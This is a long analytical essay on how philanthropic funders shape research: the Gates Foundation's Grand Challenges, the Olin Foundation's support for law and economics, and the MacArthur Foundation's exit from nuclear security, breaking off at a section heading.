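Some projects would receive their full grant only if they met interim research milestones. A team awarded $15 million might therefore have been able to count on only part of it. How much this discourages exploration depends on what the milestone requires. Suppose a team is coating a vaccine to protect it from heat. If the milestone is to find out whether the coated vaccine survives a month at 40°C, the team can meet it by running a good test, whatever the result. If the vaccine has to survive, the team has reason to propose a coating it already knows will work. A funder that wants a vaccine rather than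 a productive scientist may still prefer the stricter milestone, because it frees money for another team if the coating fails.

In 2010 the foundation declined to renew more than two-thirds of its Grand Challenges grants, according to POZ, an American magazine about HIV, summarising a *New York Times* report. Some projects had met scientific or political obstacles, while others lost funding because the foundation's goals had changed or other programmes were doing better. A scientist could therefore do everything she had promised and still lose her funding, so she could not count on support much beyond her current grant. HHMI was much more lenient at its investigators' first review.

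The foundation did what Brest recommends when it moved money away from projects that no longer looked promising. But five years was a short time to judge this kind of research, and Gates later came to think so too.

### "Naive" about time

Gates had expected several heat-stable vaccines by 2010. "We were naïve when we began," he told the *New York Times* that year. He gave the programme an A for drawing attention to how science might save lives. But according to a summary by KFF, an American health policy organisation, he had thought some projects would already be saving lives, and now expected this to take about ten more years.

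By then the foundation had also launched Grand Challenges Explorations, which began in 2008 and offered $100,000 for an early test of an idea. Applicants wrote two pages and needed no preliminary data, and those whose tests went well could apply for up to $1 million more. The average grant from the original programme would have paid for about 110 of the $100,000 grants. Explorations made it much easier for an unknown scientist with an untested idea to get money, although the foundation still chose the topics. Ideas that needed several years to show promise were still a poor fit.

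HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'* reports that Gates again called himself naive at the programme's tenth anniversary. The foundation had spent $1 billion on Grand Challenges programmes, and no project had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives. The foundation estimated that 20% of the original projects were on track to have a real-world effect, about what Gates said he had expected. That would be nine projects at roughly $50 million each, which could be a bargain if even one of them prevented a major disease. Varmus, who had chaired the board's executive committee, was less sure and said "We don't know" whether the programme was a success.

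Gates also wanted to bring more leading scientists into global health, and he thought the programme had clearly done so, citing the many clever people now involved. This doesn't show how many had moved from other subjects, and Myers found that NIH's targeted calls mostly attracted scientists who were already close to the topic.

Milestones can't correct a poorly chosen goal. Three grants totaling about $14.6 million funded work on vaccines that don't need refrigeration. The research produced good ideas, but the foundation largely abandoned the effort because Africa's whole system for distributing vaccines relies on refrigeration, so bringing the technology to market made little sense. A team could have met every target for heat stability without anyone discovering this.

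One of Gates's favourite projects did better. An Australian team had proposed infecting mosquitoes with bacteria that would shorten their lives, so that fewer would live long enough to spread dengue fever. The team later found that the bacteria also stopped mosquitoes from passing on the virus. In 2021, 16 years after the first grant, a randomised trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta found that releasing mosquitoes carrying the bacteria cut dengue cases by 77%. The method differed slightly from the one the team had set out to develop. The team was able to make use of its discovery because the foundation had funded it for long enough and given it enough freedom.

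The US Agency for International Development, which copied the Grand Challenges format, reported benefits much sooner. By 2014 it estimated that a cheap antiseptic gel for newborns' umbilical cords had saved 5,000 lives in Nepal. The agency's head said it had designed its version to have a large effect quickly. Funders can get quick results this way, but mainly from products that need little new science.

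### Where the foundation's money went

Grand Challenges was always a small part of the foundation's spending. In *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009) examined all 1,094 global health grants, worth $8.95 billion, that the foundation listed on its websites for 1998 to 2007. They classified each grant by recipient, activity and disease, and split the money evenly when a grant fitted several categories.

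| Type of work | Share of the money |
|---|---|
| Basic science and development of new products | 36.5% |
| Delivering health care | 24.1% |
| Buying and supplying drugs, vaccines and other goods | 17.6% |
| Applied health research | 11.4% |
| Advocacy | 3.5% |
| Food fortification and agricultural research | 2.6% |
| Other | 4.3% |

Non-profit organisations received 37% of the money, universities received 20%, and partnerships such as the GAVI Alliance, which buys vaccines for poor countries, received 33%. Twenty organisations shared 65% of the total. One of them, a Seattle non-profit called PATH, received $949 million. McCoy and colleagues wondered whether such an organisation was an independent grantee or an agent of the foundation. International bodies received 40% of the money. Of the rest, 82% went to recipients in the United States and only 5% to recipients in low-income and middle-income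 countries. Universities in those countries received 12 of the 231 university grants.

McCoy and colleagues worried that the foundation's emphasis on technology drew attention away from poverty and weak health systems. McCoy still held this view in 2014, when he told HeraldNet that the main harm was the opportunity cost of looking for new solutions instead of removing the barriers to existing ones. This criticism only partly fits the foundation's spending, since 42% of the money in the study went to delivering care or supplying existing products. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and add that governments and other donors are responsible for health systems.

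The study also shows that the foundation gave different recipients very different terms. WHO received $336 million through 69 grants, while GAVI received $1.5 billion through five, including $750 million over ten years as general support. The foundation had representatives on the governing bodies of many of the partnerships it funded, whereas WHO answers to governments. The foundation may have been more willing to give long, flexible grants where it had some say in how the recipient used them. If so, a recipient's apparent freedom would partly reflect how closely it already agreed with the foundation.

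Several malaria researchers with large Gates grants objected to the analysis. In *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to *The Lancet*, they called it a serious flaw that the analysis did not count organisations that receive money through the main grantee. McCoy and colleagues had acknowledged this gap. It matters a good deal for judging who benefits, because GAVI and similar bodies pass much of their money on to poor countries, but it matters less for judging who sets the research agenda. A laboratory in Ghana that receives part of a grant to an American university probably has less say over the research question than the university and the foundation do.

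The Lancet's editors had invited the foundation to reply to the study and were sorry that it declined. They urged it to explain its decisions openly, match its grants more closely to the global burden of disease, and invest more in research in poor countries. They also credited it with beginning "an important new era of scientific commitment" to global health, as quoted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gates Foundation Impacts/The Lancet* (2009).

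### Dollars and deaths

Critics who say that the foundation neglects some diseases often compare funding with deaths. McCoy and colleagues quote an example from *Misfinancing Global Health* (Sridhar and Batniji, 2008), which covered the World Bank, the US government, the Gates Foundation and the Global Fund, a partnership that pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2005 these four funders spent $1,029 for every death from HIV/AIDS, about 320 times the $3.21 they spent for every death from non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease.

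The comparison is weak evidence about the Gates Foundation alone, because the US government also had a very large AIDS programme. Funding per death is also a poor guide to where another dollar would do the most good. Drug companies and rich governments already spend heavily on heart disease, and patients in poor countries can eventually use some of the resulting treatments, but malaria patients mostly can't pay enough to attract a drug company. McCoy and colleagues concede that the foundation may have been filling gaps that markets and other funders had left.

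They also cite two studies that deal more directly with research. One found that HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of all spending on new products for neglected diseases, about a fifth of which came from the foundation. The other concluded that too much of the money for child health research went to new technologies and too little to getting existing ones used. These studies are stronger evidence that the foundation favoured certain kinds of research, but they don't show that it took money away from other kinds, since much of what it spent might otherwise have gone to no health research at all.

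### Malaria scientists and their reviewers

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, sent his director general a memo about the Gates Foundation's influence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) reports that he described many leading malaria scientists as "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding linked to that of others in the group. He argued that independent reviews were becoming harder to get because each scientist had an interest in protecting the others' work. He also feared that the foundation would use research it favoured to guide WHO's recommendations.

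Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed. He told The New York Times that the foundation did not "hold captive" the scientists it supported and that "we encourage a lot of external review". WHO also said that Kochi's views were not its own (Women's Bioethics Blog, 2008). Kochi had some reason to exaggerate, since WHO stood to lose influence if the foundation gained it.

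The best defence of the foundation is that malaria research had been badly short of money. The world spent about $84 million a year on it in the late 1990s, and McCoy and colleagues say the foundation helped to roughly treble this. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) puts the foundation's own spending on malaria research at about $1.2 billion since 2000, or some $150 million a year. If other funders had kept spending $84 million a year, the foundation would have provided nearly two-thirds of a total of about $234 million. The true share may be lower, because McCoy and colleagues' figures imply that all the foundation's malaria grants, including those for delivering care, came to about $1.2 billion.

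The extra money could therefore have greatly increased the amount of malaria research while also making it harder to find independent reviewers, even for a funder that encouraged external review. If a foundation funds 20% of the scientists competent to judge a proposal, there is a 51% chance that three reviewers chosen at random will include none of its grantees. If it funds 60%, the chance falls to 6%.

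Grantees may be competing for the next grant, so they won't necessarily go easy on one another. Kochi's concern is more plausible for scientists who share a large project, because criticism of one part could endanger the whole project's funding. Neither he nor Yamada appears to have offered evidence about the reviews themselves.

The foundation's effect on what malaria researchers studied is easier to see. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, which most experts had considered unrealistic for decades. According to KFF's summary of a *Seattle Times* report, the foundation then put much more emphasis on a vaccine that would stop people from infecting mosquitoes. People who received it could still catch malaria, so it would be of little direct use to them, but it could be very valuable to an eradication campaign. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of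 Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reports that Kochi thought mosquito nets were a better use of the money and accused the foundation of pressing scientists to follow its approach.

Funding a new goal of this kind widens the range of research if it supports work that nobody else would have done, but narrows it if scientists drop other promising projects to take part. Brest's defence of specialised funders assumes that other funders will support the alternatives. Malaria researchers could be much less sure of that than American schools could, because one foundation provided perhaps half or more of the money for malaria research.

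### Whose strategy?

Hal Harvey, Brest's co-author on *Money Well Spent*, later published a letter in *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* regretting how funders had used strategic philanthropy. *Nonprofit Quarterly* criticized him for blaming people who had taken the idea too far instead of the idea itself, and doubted that the movement's supporters had stopped wanting to control grantees.

In *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities*, Brest and Harvey still call a strong strategy essential, but warn that confusion over whether the funder's or the grantee's strategy should take priority can prevent results. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review also defends strategic philanthropy, blaming its bad reputation on top-down methods borrowed from business. Inside Philanthropy's *Is Strategic Philanthropy Heartless?* disputes the claim that strategic funders avoid risk. It points out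 that some of the most strategic foundations have funded long shots such as the campaigns for marriage equality and against global warming.

These are good answers to the charge of timidity, but a funder still needs to know when to let someone else choose the goal. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told an audience at the Hewlett Foundation that strategic philanthropy fits poorly with citizens' ability to solve problems using their own judgment. Brest thinks Schambra is too ready to excuse incompetent charities, and Brest may be right about local services. Schambra's objection is stronger for research, where scientists often know better than a foundation which problems have become solvable. A foundation insider made a similar point in Nonprofit Quarterly (2013), warning that donors who exclude outside ideas will "cut off a source of creativity".

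Grand Challenges tried to avoid this by asking scientists for ideas before it set its goals, which seems clearly better than setting them alone. This did not prevent the mistake about refrigeration, perhaps because the people who suggest scientific challenges are mostly scientists, and those who run vaccine deliveries know different things. The foundation relaunched the programme in 2014 with a scope that goes beyond health. By then, more of the new grants were going to organisations in developing countries, though most new grants still had milestones.

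### A foundation with a closing date

In May 2025 Gates announced that the foundation would spend about $200 billion over twenty years and close at the end of 2045. It had planned to continue for two decades after his death. Its main aims until it closes are to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, protect the next generation from deadly infectious diseases, and lift millions of people out of poverty. In August 2025 it also promised $2.5 billion by 2030 for research and development in women's health, including pregnancy and contraception. Maternal health had received 2% of the money that McCoy and colleagues counted, or about $180 million over ten years.

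The foundation's closing date gives it a reason to spend quickly, which should help projects that are nearly ready but is less good for slow research. Five years into Grand Challenges, Bill Gates could see that even the most promising projects would need at least another decade, making at least fifteen years from grant to use. A project that takes fifteen years would have to start by the end of 2030 to be in use before the foundation closes. After that, the foundation will have to favour work that is closer to use, or fund research that someone else will need to finish. Finding another funder will be hardest in fields where the foundation already pays for much of the work.

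## The Olin Foundation and law and economics

The American industrialist John M. Olin set up a foundation in 1953 that later spent about $70 million on a school of legal thought called law and economics. Its scholars use ideas from economics, such as incentives and efficiency, to explain why the law is as it is and to argue for what it should be. On this view, for example, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause.

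The foundation set no milestones like those the Gates Foundation attached to Grand Challenges, and it let universities run the programmes it paid for. Law and economics moved from the fringe of legal scholarship to the mainstream, and judges who took a course at a centre Olin had funded seem to have ruled differently afterwards. It is much harder to tell how far the money changed what law professors studied.

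### Centres, fellowships and a closing date

The foundation made its first grant for this work in 1974, giving $100,000 for a centre at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. Henry Manne, a law professor who was good at organising and raising money, ran the centre. He had turned down a job at Yale because Miami would let him do as he liked. The foundation went on to fund programmes at Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Columbia, Virginia, Michigan, Cornell and other leading universities.

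Harvard's first grant, for example, provided $900,000 for courses, professors' research, visiting lecturers, seminars, conferences, student fellowships and two $2,000 prizes for the year's best papers, according to Burlingame's *New Program Ties Ec and Law*. Elsewhere, Olin money also endowed professorships. From 1997 the foundation worked with the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, to fund one- to two-year posts for conservatives who wanted to become law professors.

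Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* puts the foundation's funding for law and economics at more than $68 million from 1977 to 2002, or about $2.6 million a year. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* divides a similar total into about $50 million for work within law schools and $20 million for individual research and special programmes. If the first figure excludes grants after 2002, the full amount was higher, because Harvard received another $10 million in 2003. That gift exceeded the $8.2 million Stanford received in all, so Harvard was probably among the largest recipients.

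The foundation gave long-term support to Harvard's centre from 1985 and Stanford's programme from 1987, and made large final gifts to both as it prepared to close. In The Harvard Crimson's *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift*, Steven Shavell, the economist who founded Harvard's centre, said he hoped to make the money last "a good many years", which suggests that Harvard's gift had no fixed end date. Programme directors couldn't have known in the 1980s that the foundation would support them for so long, but they could probably expect funding for much longer than a scientist with a three-year project grant.

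According to Open Society Foundations, James Piereson ran the foundation for 20 years, until it had spent its money and closed in 2005. A planned closure was less of a problem for Olin than it may be for the Gates Foundation, because universities could keep the professors and seminars going. Stanford's Olin programme had hosted 135 outside speakers by the final gift and has since passed 200. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) reports that the Kauffman Foundation, which promotes entrepreneurship, also funded the field, putting an initial $10 million into a law and economics initiative, including $2.8 million for research at eight law schools. Several of those schools had been Olin grantees.

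### Why the officers left the conclusions to scholars

The foundation had political reasons for supporting the field. Teles draws on its internal papers in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. He found that conservative foundations saw in the field "a powerful critique of state intervention in the economy" and a way into elite law schools (quoted in Mayeux, 2014, *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of "Law and Economics"*).

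Olin could have pursued these aims by paying a think tank to argue for deregulation. Instead, it funded elite law schools, where it had very little control over how its money was used. Its officers accepted this because they thought economics was inherently more conservative, and more scientific, than most of what law schools taught. If they were right, funding more economics would tend to produce the conclusions they wanted without Olin having to choose them. Warren Weaver similarly chose a field to fund at the Rockefeller Foundation, but he did not expect the research to favour one side in politics.

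Leaving scholars alone also made their work more persuasive. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a regulation does more harm than good, and would rule against it only if she thought harm more likely than not. A paid advocate who calls the regulation harmful won't change her mind, since he would say so whether or not it was true. But suppose an economist always reports his results, and uses a method that correctly classifies every harmful regulation but misclassifies half of the good ones as harmful. He will call 70% of regulations harmful, and be right about 57% of those. The judge should therefore follow a negative report even if she knows the method is biased, so she would rule against 70% of regulations instead of none. Economists who studied Manne's courses for judges use a theory of this kind to explain why academic teaching could be more effective than open advocacy.

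Teles describes a drawback of the officers' approach by comparing it with Manne's. Manne eventually became dean of George Mason University's law school, where he could hire people who shared his free-market views. Farrell (2009), in *Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics*, summarises Teles's conclusion that Olin gained influence over the field but lost ideological coherence, while Manne built a coherent school with less influence. Law and economics at the elite schools became more mathematical, and moderate liberals increasingly dominated it.

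Some of the money had little effect on the fellows it supported. In *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a former Olin Fellow at Yale recalls that the law school gave financial aid only according to need. Olin's money therefore replaced aid that the fellows would have received anyway, and the school could spend its own funds on other things. The only special duty or benefit he remembers is an annual reception. In a 2000 memo, the foundation celebrated that 61 former fellows were professors at American law schools. Teles thinks some of them would have succeeded regardless, and the former fellow calls that an understatement. Like the count of Rockefeller-funded Nobel prizewinners, the figure is a poor measure of the funding's effect unless we know how similar people did without the money.

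The foundation seems to have judged its programmes mostly by such signs. Explaining the 2003 gift to Harvard Law School, Piereson praised the school's "impressive commitment" and its strong teaching and research (Harvard Law School, 2003). Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* reports 296 working papers and 369 research grants to faculty and students. These figures show that the programme was active, but not whether anyone studied a question they would otherwise have ignored.

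Conservative funders changed course even though they measured so little. Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) credits a small group of them with criticising their own strategy for the legal movement, changing it and succeeding as a result. Teles likewise describes people learning by trial and error, and the foundation eventually fell out with Manne himself.

Farrell doubts that the loss of coherence did much harm. He argues that a diluted set of ideas can spread further because it looks technical and uncontroversial. His example is Robert Litan, a former Clinton administration official who led the Kauffman initiative and described law and economics as politically neutral. Farrell thinks few people on the centre-left would have described protecting markets from regulation that way thirty years earlier. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, ranks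 academic law and economics as the least important of the three parts of the conservative legal movement that Teles covers. The disagreement is partly about the movement's purpose. The field won few cases for conservatives directly, but it changed the way many of their opponents argued about policy.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

Manne's best-known programme was a two-week economics course for federal judges, which his centre ran once or twice a year from 1976 to 1998. It usually took place at a beach resort, and the centre paid the judges' expenses and invited their families. The lecturers ranged from Milton Friedman, a leading advocate of free markets, to the more liberal Paul Samuelson. George Priest, who often taught on the course, thought it was less balanced than it looked, because Manne gave the liberals safe topics. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly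 dangerous," he wrote. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured how attendance affected the judges' work. They matched attendance records, obtained partly through freedom of information requests, to about 200,000 federal appeal court decisions between 1970 and 2005, and to about a million criminal sentences from the lower federal courts, starting in 1992.

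Like the study of HHMI investigators, this one used difference-in-differences, but its main comparison includes only judges who attended the course at some point. For example, it compares the change in a judge who took the course in 1978 with the change in a colleague on the same court who took it in 1982. The two would have heard similar cases, because courts assign cases largely at random. The course also had more applicants than places for most of its first decade and admitted judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. The method can detect only short-run effects, because the colleague soon takes the course too.

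To measure economic language, Ash and colleagues started from a list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Because these terms are rare in judicial opinions, the researchers used software that learns which words appear in similar contexts, and scored each opinion by how close its vocabulary was to the list.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Main reason for caution |
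|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.5 for the period before 1987 | The effect fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been moving this way |
| Conservative votes in appeals on labour and regulation | Up 5 to 30 percentage points | Researchers had coded only 5% of cases |
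| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 percentage points | An earlier trend might explain part of the rise |
| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20% | The result depends more on the statistical method |

The change in language is the most convincing result, because the judges showed no sign of it before they attended. They seem to have learned the concepts of economics but not its methods, since their use of statistical language didn't rise and may have fallen.

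The finding about votes against agencies matters more for policy, but the evidence for it is weaker. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges were already voting against agencies more often in the years before they took the course. This pattern disappears with some reasonable changes to the method, but Ash and colleagues accept that judges may have chosen to attend when they were already becoming more conservative.

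The harsher sentences are surprising because criminal law was not a major part of the course. One possible reason is that economists often justify punishment as a deterrent. The rise was larger for crimes unrelated to drugs, at 8 percentage points, while the rise for drug crimes was too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern fits what the judges heard, since Friedman usually opened his lectures with the case for legalising drugs.

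Ash and colleagues estimate that the course might account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by appeal judges between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply their lowest estimate, 5 percentage points, by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. Using the 30-point estimate instead would give 12 points, more than half of the rise, so the course's true contribution could be small or large.

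Ash and colleagues' claims became more cautious before the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their study in 2026. In a 2017 draft, they wrote that the training predicted some decisions better than a judge's political party did. In the summary of a later working paper, they listed laxer rulings on monopolies among the effects, but in the 2024 manuscript they called that evidence mixed because it came from only about 100 cases.

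The study is good evidence that two weeks of teaching can influence powerful officials, at least for a few years. It is weaker evidence about the Olin Foundation, because businesses and other foundations also paid for the courses. It also doesn't show whether the money changed research. Manne ran an earlier summer course for law professors. It would be more useful to know whether their articles moved towards economic questions after they attended, compared with articles by professors who took the course a few years later.

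### Would the field have grown anyway?

Law and economics was well established at the University of Chicago before Olin funded it. The law school had employed professors interested in economics since the 1930s, and Aaron Director founded the *Journal of Law and Economics* there in 1958. Ronald Coase published the field's most famous article in 1960. Richard Posner, who joined the Chicago faculty in 1969, applied economics to one area of law after another and published a widely read synthesis in 1973, a year before Olin's first grant. The legal scholar Douglas Baird told Teles that Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write that everything people thought about it was wrong, and the specialists would reply that they were only 80% wrong. Baird thought Posner was often mistaken, but that people talked about the subject differently afterwards.

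Other universities had also started work in law and economics without Olin money. Shavell joined Harvard's law faculty in 1980, five years before the foundation began to support his centre. He told Burlingame that the law school had offered courses, seminars and discussion papers in the field for years, and that the grant prompted it to combine them in a formal programme. He added that Yale, Stanford and Chicago had long run similar programmes. Stanford didn't receive Olin money until 1987.

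Broader changes also helped the field. Cowen (2009), in *One economist's perspective on the law and economics movement*, gives most of the credit to law schools' growing emphasis on research. Economic arguments are usually short and fairly easy to check, which helped the scholars who made them once publications counted for more in hiring. Cowen, an economist at George Mason, thinks Manne may have shifted or accelerated trends that later became mainstream. Mayeux describes two other explanations. The historian Daniel Rodgers links the field's rise to a wider enthusiasm for markets after the economic turmoil of the 1970s. Brad Snyder, a legal scholar, attributes it to a generation of young professors who were tired of their teachers' emphasis on judicial restraint.

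Teles makes the strongest case that organisers and donors mattered. He writes that it is "far from certain" that anyone else would have built the movement's institutions if Manne hadn't. Manne's courses also helped to make the field respectable, because ideas that so many judges took seriously were hard to dismiss. Philanthropy Roundtable calls it "highly doubtful" that the scholarship would have taken root as it did without Olin. But the Roundtable is an association of donors, and its account doesn't explain how much the Chicago scholars and their readers would have achieved unaided.

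Even Manne's institutions might have survived without Olin. Manne once asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing what economics implied for the law on monopolies. Ten paid within a few weeks and the eleventh soon after. Muehlhauser notes that decades of investment in free-market ideas may be a poor model for other causes, because these ideas benefited large companies and their owners, who could afford to promote them. He was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted lessons for building up research on the risks of advanced AI.

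The evidence suggests that Olin's money sped up the field's spread more than it created the field. One result from the study of judges supports this. When Ash and colleagues include judges who never attended the course in the comparison, the effect on language is no longer statistically significant. They think those judges were learning economics from other sources, in which case the course mainly helped its students learn it sooner. Olin's money probably mattered most in Miami, where Manne was building something new, and least at Yale, where student fellowships replaced existing aid.

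### More approaches, or fewer?

Olin arguably widened legal scholarship. In 1960 few legal scholars thought economics relevant outside specialties such as monopoly law, but by the 1980s they were applying it to almost every area. Other approaches still grew. Critical legal studies, a left-wing movement opposed to free-market legal thought, took shape in the 1970s, largely around professors at Harvard. Snyder counts law and economics as only one of five directions the rebellious generation took. Olin's money may even have helped rival approaches a little by freeing money in Yale's aid budget.

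The former Yale fellow, who went on to teach at George Mason, also sees a gain in rigour. He suspects that a speaker who mentions "exploited workers" will have to define exploitation at a good law school but not in a history department. But in the mid-1990s, he recalls, older scholars at legal history conferences told him they hoped his colleagues wouldn't do to legal history what they had done to other subjects.

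Farrell objects that law and economics made some questions harder to ask. Scholars who assume that markets are usually the best way to meet people's needs will discuss how little regulation markets require, and spend less time on whether voters should settle such matters collectively or who ought to gain and lose. Farrell suspects that law and economics played a large part in removing these debates from view, though he admits he can't prove it. McCluskey describes a group of scholars of law and political economy who respond especially to law and economics, which they criticise for treating markets as separate from government and superior to it. The group's existence supports Farrell's claim that law and economics became dominant, but it also shows that critics could still organise.

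Researchers could settle part of this dispute by counting articles. Olin's money reached Harvard in 1985 and Stanford in 1987, so they could compare what each faculty wrote before and after its first grant with what professors wrote at schools that had not yet received one. If economic articles increased while work in legal history and philosophy held steady, the money probably widened the field. If work in the other subjects declined, the money crowded it out. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the foundation may have picked schools already turning to economics.

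Any crowding out probably happened through hiring and prestige. Law professors draw salaries from their universities and rarely need expensive equipment, so a legal historian who disliked Olin's aims could ignore the foundation and keep working. A malaria researcher who disagreed with the Gates Foundation had far fewer ways to pay for a laboratory. But law schools have a limited number of permanent posts, and each one given to an economist is unavailable to a historian or philosopher for decades, even if the donor no longer exists.

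## The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago charity, supported experts on nuclear weapons policy for about four decades, and in its last years there it provided roughly a third of the field's philanthropic money. In 2015 it adopted the goal of eliminating the material that countries use to make nuclear weapons. Five years later it decided it couldn't reach the goal in the time it had allowed, and left the field. When the Olin Foundation closed in 2005, the law professors it had supported kept their jobs because universities paid their salaries. Many nuclear policy experts work at small think tanks that depend on grants, so a donor's departure can hurt them much more.

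An outside evaluation gave the MacArthur Foundation good reason to doubt its goal in nuclear security, but much less reason to leave the field. The exit seems to have hurt newcomers and organisations with few other donors the most, though evidence on lost jobs and research is limited.

### From broad support to a big bet

The MacArthur Foundation set up a programme on peace and security in 1984. Its report *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* says the programme made nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550 million, for policy studies, fellowships, public education and better relations between the United States and Russia. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon writes that as the Soviet Union broke up, nobody had a plan for securing its nuclear weapons until experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution drew one up. He credits MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation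 of New York as the main backers of work like this. Krepon worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that both foundations funded.

In March 2014 the programme still had broad aims. It sought to prevent nuclear terrorism, respond to countries developing nuclear capabilities, and encourage cuts in weapons, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Enhancing Nuclear Security* (2014).

Julia Stasch became head of the foundation that year and inherited 18 programmes. She began closing many of them to pay for a few "big bets", large, time-limited programmes aimed at transformative change. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* puts the total for four of these at $1.05 billion. One was on nuclear security, and the others were on climate change, criminal justice and corruption in Nigeria.

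The board endorsed the nuclear bet in December 2015. The goal was for every country to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to get rid of existing stocks. Countries had cut their weapons from 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000, but according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, they still had enough spare material for tens of thousands more. The goal was more realistic than it now sounds, because a series of summits under President Obama had led many countries to reduce or give up their stocks.

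### What the goal asked of grantees

*2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) describes the foundation's theory of change, its account of how grants to think tanks could lead governments to give up plutonium. Grantees would develop policy proposals, bring officials and experts together, and strengthen the field's organisations. By 2025, this would help stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, agreements and habits that restrain nuclear weapons. A stable regime would allow governments to negotiate an agreement on plutonium by 2030.

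Donald Trump's election in 2016 made the first step much harder because he was hostile to several of the treaties. In September 2017 the board moved more money into protecting the regime. It kept the rest of the strategy largely unchanged, although the opportunities had shrunk. The foundation thought the regime could still be stable by 2025 if a president who supported it won in 2020, and it expected this to take that president's whole term.

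The goal shifted some grants towards particular materials and officials. In 2016 MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation pledged up to $25 million over two years to secure nuclear material. Carnegie says the money went to groups that offered new ideas, worked with governments and industry, or held them to account. After 2017 MacArthur spent more on unofficial talks with countries such as Russia and Iran. It also paid for 18 fellows to work in Congress and stopped funding work on the rivalry between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons.

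Other grantees had little need to change. Princeton University had already won $980,000 for work that included discouraging countries from extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel (Nautilus Institute, *MacArthur Awards $13.4 Million to Study and Support Enhanced Nuclear Security*). The Arms Control Association, a Washington think tank, received general support. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation didn't have to reapply every year as long as its work was on track.

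These terms were generous, but how long a grantee could count on funding now depended on whether governments would give up their plutonium, which no think tank could control. Most grantees probably didn't think their funding depended on this, since MacArthur had supported the field for decades. Tierney said nobody he knew had expected the foundation to leave.

### What the evaluators found

MacArthur hired ORS Impact, a Seattle consultancy, as its evaluator in November 2017. The firm's 2020 report, by Gienapp and colleagues, covers 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million in total. The foundation asked the firm whether progress so far pointed towards the 2025 and 2030 goals, whether the theory of change was sound, and whether there were still opportunities to influence governments.

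Between May 2019 and June 2020 they interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. They looked for conclusions that several kinds of evidence supported, but acknowledged that the effects of MacArthur's money were hard to isolate.

They found that grantees had done much of what the foundation had asked. Grantees had contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to a decision to fund research on submarines that run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons. They had also worked on options for Japan's surplus plutonium and on long-term storage in Finland. Officials valued their advice, though some complained that grantees misjudged when Congress could act.

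The evidence on the fellows in Congress shows how hard it was to measure influence. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate at the time. But a senator who already cares about nuclear weapons is more likely to want a fellow, so this could easily be a selection effect. Gienapp and colleagues say it is unclear how far the fellows influenced what their hosts did.

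Progress towards the larger goals was poor. The United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran and two treaties with Russia. Talks on a treaty to stop the production of weapons material had stalled, and it wasn't clear that grantees could do anything about the causes. Gienapp and colleagues described most of the progress on the regime as "palliative", meaning that grantees had slowed a decline without reversing it. They saw no clear way to reach a stable regime by 2025 unless the political situation improved and the foundation changed its strategy.

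The evaluators suggested several possible reasons for this, including a hostile political environment, inadequate data and gaps in the theory of change. The right response depends on the reason, since a foundation might wait out a hostile president but should revise a faulty theory. The evaluators also listed ways to continue, such as supporting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and preparing for new types of reactor.

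The strategy had also had little time to work. MacArthur was still developing part of its work on American weapons policy in March 2020, three months before the evaluators stopped collecting evidence. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that people had been trying to end production of the material since the 1960s.

### From a missed goal to an exit

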